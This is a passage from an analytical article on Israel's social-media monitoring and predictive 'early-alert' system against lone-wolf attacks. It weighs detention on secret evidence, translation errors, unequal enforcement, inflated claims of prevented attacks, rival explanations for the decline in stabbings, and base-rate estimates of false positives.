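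The army's spokesman replied that it issues administrative detention orders only when "established security information" makes an arrest necessary, and only after careful examination. Officers had said in 2016 that an analyst, not the software, made the decision. This answers Nashif's point about the machine, but the analyst was still predicting what a person would do. Katz accepted that the arrests might include "borderline cases" and argued that preventing attacks justified the risk. He and the critics therefore agree that Israel may have jailed people who had not decided to attack, but disagree about whether that was acceptable.

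Secret evidence makes such mistakes harder to correct. A judge reviews every order, according to the army, but in Makhtoob's case the judge read material that neither Makhtoob nor his lawyer, Khalil Zaher, could see. A judge can notice that the evidence is thin, but a detainee who doesn't know what is in the file can't tell the judge that a message was a joke or that an informant had a grudge. Zaher argued that the army was using administrative detention as "an easy way out" of a proper investigation. The army could answer that disclosure would expose informants and interception methods, which is a serious concern in some cases but hardly when the evidence is a public Facebook post.

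Human Rights Watch also objects on privacy grounds, which apply to everyone whose posts the agencies scanned, including people they never arrested. It cites the UN human rights office's view that collecting and analysing even public posts interferes with privacy. A state must therefore show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and it cannot do this for each person when it scans a whole population. When Human Rights Watch asked for details in 2019, the prime minister's office replied on the Shin Bet's behalf that the agency acted within its legal powers and that "disclosure might reveal work methods".

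### Mourning, politics and translation

Haaretz found that the posts prosecutors brought to court included direct calls for violence against Israelis, a farewell message from a 17-year-old in Hebron, verses from the Quran, photographs of martyrs and comments about al-Aqsa or resistance to the occupation. Addameer, which analysed more than 30 charge sheets from 2016 and 2017, argues that the courts are punishing ordinary expressions of grief and national pride. Human Rights Watch argues that the army treats opposition to the occupation as incitement without showing that anyone meant or understood the words as a call to violence.

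The army denies this. Its spokesman told Haaretz that prosecutors bring charges over "severe language that incites to terror and grave violence". In 2019 the army and Israel's supporters said that Human Rights Watch overlooked incitement and links to terrorism among people it presented as victims, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Human Rights Watch accuses Israel, Facebook of crackdown on free speech*.

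Both sides can find support in al-Masri's posts. Addameer says they included posts "mourning martyrs". VICE reports that in one he honoured his cousin, who had bombed a Jerusalem pizza restaurant in 2001 and killed 15 people, and that in another he showed a handgun and declared that some people learn respect only through violence. In honouring his cousin, he was both mourning a relative and praising a mass murderer. As VICE describes the two posts, he did not tell anyone to attack a particular target in either.

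At least one military judge disagreed with prosecutors about detaining people for what they published. In August 2016 Israeli forces closed Sanabel Radio, a station near Hebron, and arrested five staff members over its broadcasts and Facebook page. Addameer reports that in October the judge ordered their release on bail, finding that some posts could count as inciting but did not call on the public to act, and citing the defendants' freedom of expression. The prosecution appealed and won. Three of the five later received sentences of 16 to 22 months.

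Judges and interrogators may also be working from Hebrew translations of Arabic posts. Yonatan Mendel, a scholar of Arabic, told Haaretz that such translations often lose the political and linguistic context. He said that Israelis hear a call for violence in "intifada", but that in Arabic the word also covers demonstrations and nonviolent resistance, and that *shahid* refers primarily to a victim.

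Dareen Tatour, a Palestinian citizen of Israel whom police arrested in October 2015 over a poem, told Addameer that the court's translation had turned "martyr" into "terrorist". The martyrs in the poem included two murdered Palestinian children. A civil court sentenced her to five months in prison in 2018. Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, raised the same objection on behalf of Raja Eghbaria, whom prosecutors charged in 2018 over ten posts. *The Persecution of Raja Eghbaria*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that Adalah's lawyers argued the Hebrew translations had distorted several of the posts, including one with a phrase about offering condolences. The clearest mistake came in October 2017, when police arrested a Palestinian worker over a post they took to be a threat. VICE reports that they released him after realising it meant "Good morning".

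Neither Hirsch nor the army spokesman addressed translation in the comments Haaretz printed. Better translators would have helped the worker and might have helped Zariqat, but would not settle every case. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2018 interrogators questioned the journalist Alaa al-Rimawi about a news clip in which he had used "martyr" for a man killed after shooting a settler. The translation was correct, and the dispute was over whether using this common word for him amounted to praise.

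The uncertainty affects people who have never been arrested. A journalist in Ramallah told Human Rights Watch that she had "no idea" what counted as incitement and had become afraid of what she posted. Hamza Zbeidat, who works for a development organisation, said he had stopped giving opinions on public political issues. Such caution silences lawful opinion and could deprive analysts of the posts they were relying on, though some officials might regard it as useful deterrence.

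### Arabic and Hebrew posts

Rights groups also accuse Israel of applying the law to only one side. The Berl Katznelson Foundation, an Israeli institute affiliated with the Labor Party, counted 175,000 calls for violence in Hebrew online between June 2015 and May 2016, half of them against Arabs. According to Leach, 7amleh counted 675,000 posts against Arabs and Palestinians by 60,000 Hebrew-speaking Facebook users in 2016. 7amleh's figure is much larger partly because it includes slanderous and provocative posts as well as threats.

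Israeli police conducted 594 incitement investigations between September 2015 and the end of 2016, according to police figures in Haaretz. Arabs were suspects in more than half, and there were nearly three times as many indictments against Arabs as against Jews. Some Jews were therefore indicted, which contradicts openDemocracy's claim that Israel never punishes Jews for such posts and Addameer's claim that no Israeli has been arrested for incitement. Nashif was more accurate in telling VICE that there were "just a few cases" against Jewish Israelis and hundreds against Palestinians.

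Arabs made up a somewhat larger share of those indicted than of those investigated, which could reflect bias among prosecutors or more serious posts. Haaretz gives no count of violent posts in Arabic to compare with the Hebrew ones, so the figures don't show how likely a post in either language was to lead to a charge.

Human Rights Watch notes that the military orders do not apply to the more than 400,000 Israeli settlers in the West Bank, because they live under Israeli civil law. A settler and a Palestinian who posted the same sentence would face different courts, and the Palestinian could go to prison for twice as long. Officials could defend the early-alert system's focus on Palestinians by pointing out that Palestinians were carrying out the stabbings, but that would not explain this difference in the law.

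## Did it stop attacks, and how many of those flagged were dangerous?

Israeli officials have claimed anything from dozens of prevented attacks to more than 2,000. Much of the difference arises because some officials counted attacks the agencies believed they had stopped, while others counted everyone the agencies had arrested or warned.

### What the official figures count

The highest figure, from a June 2017 speech by Shin Bet head Nadav Argaman, almost certainly counts people the system had flagged, not attacks it had stopped. The Fox News headline referred to 2,000 "attacks" prevented in the previous year, but the text quoted Argaman as speaking of "more than 2,000 potential lone wolf terrorists". Other translations make a weaker claim. The Algemeiner's *Shin Bet Chief* (2017) quotes him as "locating" these people, and Israel National News as having identified them. Both start the count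 at the beginning of 2016, so it covers about 18 months. *Shin Bet chief warns of 'real world surprises'* (Bob, 2017), in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the responses included warnings and arrests by the Palestinian Authority. Harel's report two months before the speech gave a similar count of 2,200 flagged people, most of whom only received warnings.

A figure of 2,000 attacks over 18 months, or about 110 a month, would also be hard to believe. Israel's Foreign Ministry, in *Simultaneous terror attacks*, counts 77 stabbings, shootings and car-rammings in October 2015, the worst month of the wave, when the army was getting no warnings. Palestinians would have had to plan more attacks per month in the calmer period than they carried out at the peak. That is possible if most planned attacks are never carried out, but then many of the 2,000 might not have happened even if the Shin Bet had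 done nothing.

Argaman had given lower figures to a parliamentary committee in March 2017. *Israel Foiled 400 Terrorists in 2016*, a Haaretz report by Lis, says he told the committee that the agency had foiled over 400 potential terrorists in 2016. He also said it had frustrated 344 major attacks, of which 184 involved guns and only 86 involved knives or vehicles. BICOM, a British organisation that publishes briefings on Israel, points out that his figures leave out attacks that the army and police prevented. The Foreign Ministry's count, which covers all the security forces, lists 100 stabbings and 12 car-rammings thwarted in 2016. Those 112 are the closest thing to an official count of the attacks the early-alert system was meant to stop, though soldiers at a checkpoint could have stopped some of them without an alert.

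In later years the Shin Bet reported "potential lone-wolf attacks" as a separate category. *Shin Bet head* (Bob, 2018) explains that this category covers people whom the agency arrested or warned before they attacked. By that definition, the agency can count a warning call to a teenager's parents as a prevented attack. Argaman reported 1,100 such cases for 2017 and 590 for the year to November 2018.

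Yaari estimates that Israel thwarted roughly 400 assaults, including some 20 kidnapping plots, and credits both the Shin Bet's informants and online monitoring. He calls this "almost half of all planned attacks". He also counts about 400 attacks that went ahead, so he seems to have added the two numbers and assumed that there were no other plans. That total leaves out attacks that people planned but then decided not to carry out.

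Yisrael Katz, the intelligence minister, did not say what period his "hundreds" covered or how he arrived at the figure. In Israel Hayom's *Finding terrorist needles in the Internet haystack* (2019), Arik Barbing, a former head of the Shin Bet's cyber division, also claimed "hundreds" over three years. He said that in most of those cases, half of the initial intelligence had come from the internet.

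In Inquirer's *Israeli authorities foil Palestinian attacks through social media monitoring* (2018), the public security minister, Gilad Erdan, claimed that Israeli authorities had foiled over 200 attacks. Later that year, Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, said in the New York Post's *We can learn from Israel's anti-terror methods* that over 200 people had confessed under arrest to planning attacks. This is probably the same figure.

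### Why a prevented attack is hard to verify

The evidence that someone was about to attack can be strong or almost nonexistent. The 17-year-old whom police stopped on her way to Tapuah Junction was carrying a knife. Someone who had posted a farewell message might have attacked that afternoon or not at all. If the Shin Bet warned a young man because he fitted the profile and he then did not attack, the warning may have deterred him, or he may never have been dangerous.

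Questioning a flagged teenager would not necessarily reveal whether he was dangerous. The army's briefing officer said that a week before an attack "the kid doesn't know that he is a terrorist yet", according to the Haaretz investigation that AURDIP reposted. If so, a future attacker and a harmless teenager could both truthfully deny having a plan.

The figure of 200 is more persuasive than the larger ones because it is based on confessions, which are better evidence. But these people confessed in custody, and neither Erdan nor Danon published a list of cases that anyone could check. People who wanted to be arrested, like the young women who waved knives at soldiers from a distance, also had a reason to confess. Courts seldom tested the confessions, because the usual charge was incitement.

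### When the attacks fell

Katz's main argument was that the results proved the method right. "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks," he told Haaretz. Attacks did fall steeply, according to the Foreign Ministry's monthly figures, which include attempted stabbings in the count of stabbings.

| Month | Stabbings | Shootings | Car-rammings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
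| October 2015 | 55 | 14 | 8 | 77 |
| November 2015 | 44 | 18 | 13 | 75 |
| December 2015 | 37 | 22 | 14 | 73 |
| January 2016 | 28 | 15 | 3 | 46 |
| February 2016 | 28 | 11 | 1 | 40 |
| March 2016 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 29 |
| April 2016 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

For the rest of 2016, there were between 7 and 18 attacks a month. Ynet, which counts only attacks by people from the West Bank, reports a steeper early fall, from 59 in October 2015 to 21 in January 2016.

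No official has published when the early-alert system began operating, but it does not seem to have been stopping attackers by mid-January. On 18 January the army's chief of staff, Eisenkot, admitted that there had been no warning of any of the 101 stabbings. That alone does not prove that there was no working system, because the 101 would not include attacks the army had stopped in time. But in the edited text of his speech, Eisenkot says more broadly that since the stabbings began "we have been unable to provide advanced warnings".

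The first reports of success appeared in March. The Jewish Chronicle wrote that the security forces were "beginning to prevent" attacks through social media. In mid-March The Jewish Press (2016) relayed an Israeli television report that the Shin Bet, Military Intelligence and Central Command had developed a keyword-search algorithm that had helped stop dozens of attacks. A few days later Ben David was still dismissing such algorithms in his INSS article. In April The Economist reported that monitoring had allowed the army to stop some attackers "in recent weeks".

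Attacks had fallen by almost two-thirds according to Ynet's figures, or by 40 percent according to the Foreign Ministry's, before anyone reported that the monitoring was working. The system cannot explain much of that early decline. It could have contributed to the later drop, from 40 attacks in February to 10 in April, but attacks were already falling and might have kept falling without it.

Arrests over posts began before the software was ready. The Jewish Press cites a count by the prisoners' organisation Addameer of as many as 150 cases since October 2015 in which online incitement was the only or main charge. Those arrests may have removed or frightened off some attackers during the winter. Katz had credited Israel's methods in general, including the early-alert system, so such an effect would support his argument about arrests but would not show that the software worked.

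Even if arrests did cause the fall, that would not show that the people arrested were the ones who would have carried out attacks. If the army detained 100 young men from a village and ten of them would have attacked someone, attacks would fall even though the other 90 were not dangerous. They might fall further if the arrests frightened others.

### Other explanations for the fall

Israel also took other measures at the same time. Yaari lists six parts of its response and calls the first, reducing tension over the Temple Mount, "arguably most important". The government outlawed the Islamic Movement groups that had confronted Jewish visitors, reinforced the ban on Jewish prayer at the site and kept politicians away. According to Yaari, the belief that al-Aqsa was in danger then faded, and stabbings in Jerusalem began to decline. This explanation fits the timing better than the early-alert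 system does, since Ben David noted in March 2016 that October's mass demonstrations over the Temple Mount had already subsided.

Events in July 2017 support Yaari's view, since the early-alert system could not keep attacks down when tension over the Temple Mount returned. After gunmen killed two police officers there, Israel installed metal detectors at the gates, and protests followed. A week after the shooting, 19-year-old Omar al-Abed stabbed three members of a family to death in the settlement of Halamish. Barbing recalled that al-Abed told his interrogators he had set out to defend al-Aqsa. The system had been running for more than a year by then, and al-Abed had posted a will on Facebook an hour and 40 minutes before the attack. Ynet's *Despite online red flags, terrorists slip under radar* attributes the failure to the volume of similar posts. Defence officials told Ynet that the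 agencies had increased their monitoring during the crisis and arrested several people over posts, but had also missed more attackers.

The Palestinian Authority's share of arrests grew over the wave, and Barbing estimates that it was responsible for about 20 percent of prevented attacks. But about 400 of the people it dealt with were on the list that Israel had given it, so the early-alert system may have contributed to some of its successes.

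Israel also put pressure on families by demolishing attackers' homes, withdrawing relatives' work permits and temporarily sealing off villages that had produced several attackers. Barbing said he personally knew of dozens of fathers who had turned in their sons, or reported them missing, because they feared losing their homes. Ben David thought demolitions had not deterred anyone, since families received stipends and new houses went up beside the rubble. Barbing's account is more specific, but he named no cases and was defending a policy his agency had supported in court.

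Raids on weapons workshops probably did the least to prevent stabbings. Yaari counts more than three dozen workshops closed in the first year, and an officer told Ynet that the price of a home-made submachine gun had risen from 2,000 to 7,000 shekels. The raids may have prevented shootings, but anyone could still take a knife from the kitchen. Disrupting Hamas, the sixth item on Yaari's list, probably also did little to prevent stabbings, because most of the attackers had no connection with the group.

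The wave may also have been subsiding on its own, as Chorev's comparison with an epidemic suggests. Barbing said that Palestinians had grown so used to martyrs that a martyr's glory sometimes lasted only "a few days or hours", which would have made imitation less attractive.

One pattern in the Foreign Ministry's figures does favour Katz. Stone-throwing fell from 250 incidents in December 2015 to 136 in April 2016, then rose to 365 in September. Stabbings also rose that September, but only to 14, compared with 37 in December. If the whole West Bank had calmed down, both should have stayed low, so something was probably holding back knife attacks in particular. It could have been the early-alert system, but it could also have been pressure on families or the fading appeal of martyrdom. The comparison is only rough, because the ministry's stone-throwing figures contain at least one obvious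 error.

Some officials were more careful than Katz. In Ynet's *Israel* (2018), Erdan called algorithms and other technology "an important factor", and Danon credited social-media monitoring "combined with other security measures". Both descriptions fit the evidence better than a claim that the system ended the wave.

### How many flags could have been wrong

A false positive is a person the system flagged who would not have attacked anyone. According to the Shin Bet, 70 percent of attackers with social-media accounts had posted "extreme and irregular" expressions. This figure does not help estimate the number of false positives. Judging whether an arrest was justified would require knowing what share of the people who posted such things went on to attack.

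Most attackers could have posted extreme material even if very few of the people who posted it became attackers. If 70 percent of the roughly 340 attackers in Chorev's count had posted such material, that would be about 238 people. If tens of thousands of people were writing such posts, as Ben David reported, about 1 percent of them, or fewer, would have been attackers.

Even a very accurate system would struggle to single out attackers. Israel Hayom reports that the agencies track hundreds of thousands of internet users each day, so suppose they monitor 500,000 people, of whom 340 would attack. Suppose the system flags 80 percent of the attackers and 2 percent of everyone else.

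- It correctly flags 80 percent of 340 people, which is 272.
- It wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 499,660 people, which is about 9,993.
- Of the 10,265 people flagged, 272 are attackers, or 2.6 percent.

The base rate, the share of monitored people who would attack, is less than one in a thousand. Even if the system caught most attackers, a small error rate among everyone else would make it flag far more harmless people than attackers. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 1,800.

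The real list, of about 2,200 people, was much shorter than the one in this example. The agencies must have used narrower criteria, or analysts must have discarded most of the software's alerts before anyone counted them. Even if the same 272 attackers had all been on the real list, they would have made up only 12 percent of it. The 400 people Israel arrested were presumably more dangerous on average than those it warned, but officials have not said how many in either group had made any preparations for an attack.

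Narrower criteria also miss more attackers. In June 2016 Muhammad Taraiyre, a 17-year-old who had written on Facebook that "death is a right", killed a 13-year-old girl in her bed in Kiryat Arba. Erdan told Al-Monitor (2016) that the agencies should have caught his posts in time. Perhaps they should have, but a system that flagged everyone who wrote about death like this would also have flagged many mourners.

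Caspi, the head of Fifth Dimension, told Haaretz that clients could choose this trade-off. He said intelligence organisations tell his firm that they "don't care about 2 or 3 percent of false positives", whereas banks are much more sensitive to them. His firm may have had no part in the early-alert system, so his remark is evidence only of what such clients in general will tolerate. It is also unclear what the percentage refers to. If he meant 2 or 3 percent of the people flagged, a list of 2,200 would contain 44 to 66 mistakes. If he meant 2 or 3 percent of all the harmless people screened, which is the usual meaning in engineering, the example above would produce between 10,000 and 15,000 mistakes.

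Katz implied that his "borderline cases" were few, but he gave no number, and the fall in attacks cannot supply one.

### What data would settle it

Outside researchers have evaluated similar systems elsewhere. The Haaretz investigation cites two studies of predictive policing by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, one in Chicago and one in Shreveport, Louisiana. Neither found that it had reduced crime. Those systems dealt with ordinary crime in American cities, so the results do not show that Israel's failed, but researchers could do a comparable study there if the Israeli agencies released their records.

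The most useful record would show how many people the system has flagged each month since it began, what the agencies did about each person, and any evidence of a weapon, a target or a plan. Researchers could then see whether attacks fell faster once the flags began, and whether they fell faster where the agencies acted on more flags.

Anyone evaluating the system would also need to know how many attackers had been on the list beforehand, including people the agencies had already warned. To measure false positives, they would need to follow people whom the system flagged but nobody arrested or warned, since a warning might have changed what a person did. If there were too few such people, the agencies could run the system on posts from before it was in use and count how many attackers and how many harmless people it flagged. The test would have to leave out the attackers whose posts officers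 had studied to build the profiles, because the system would recognise them.
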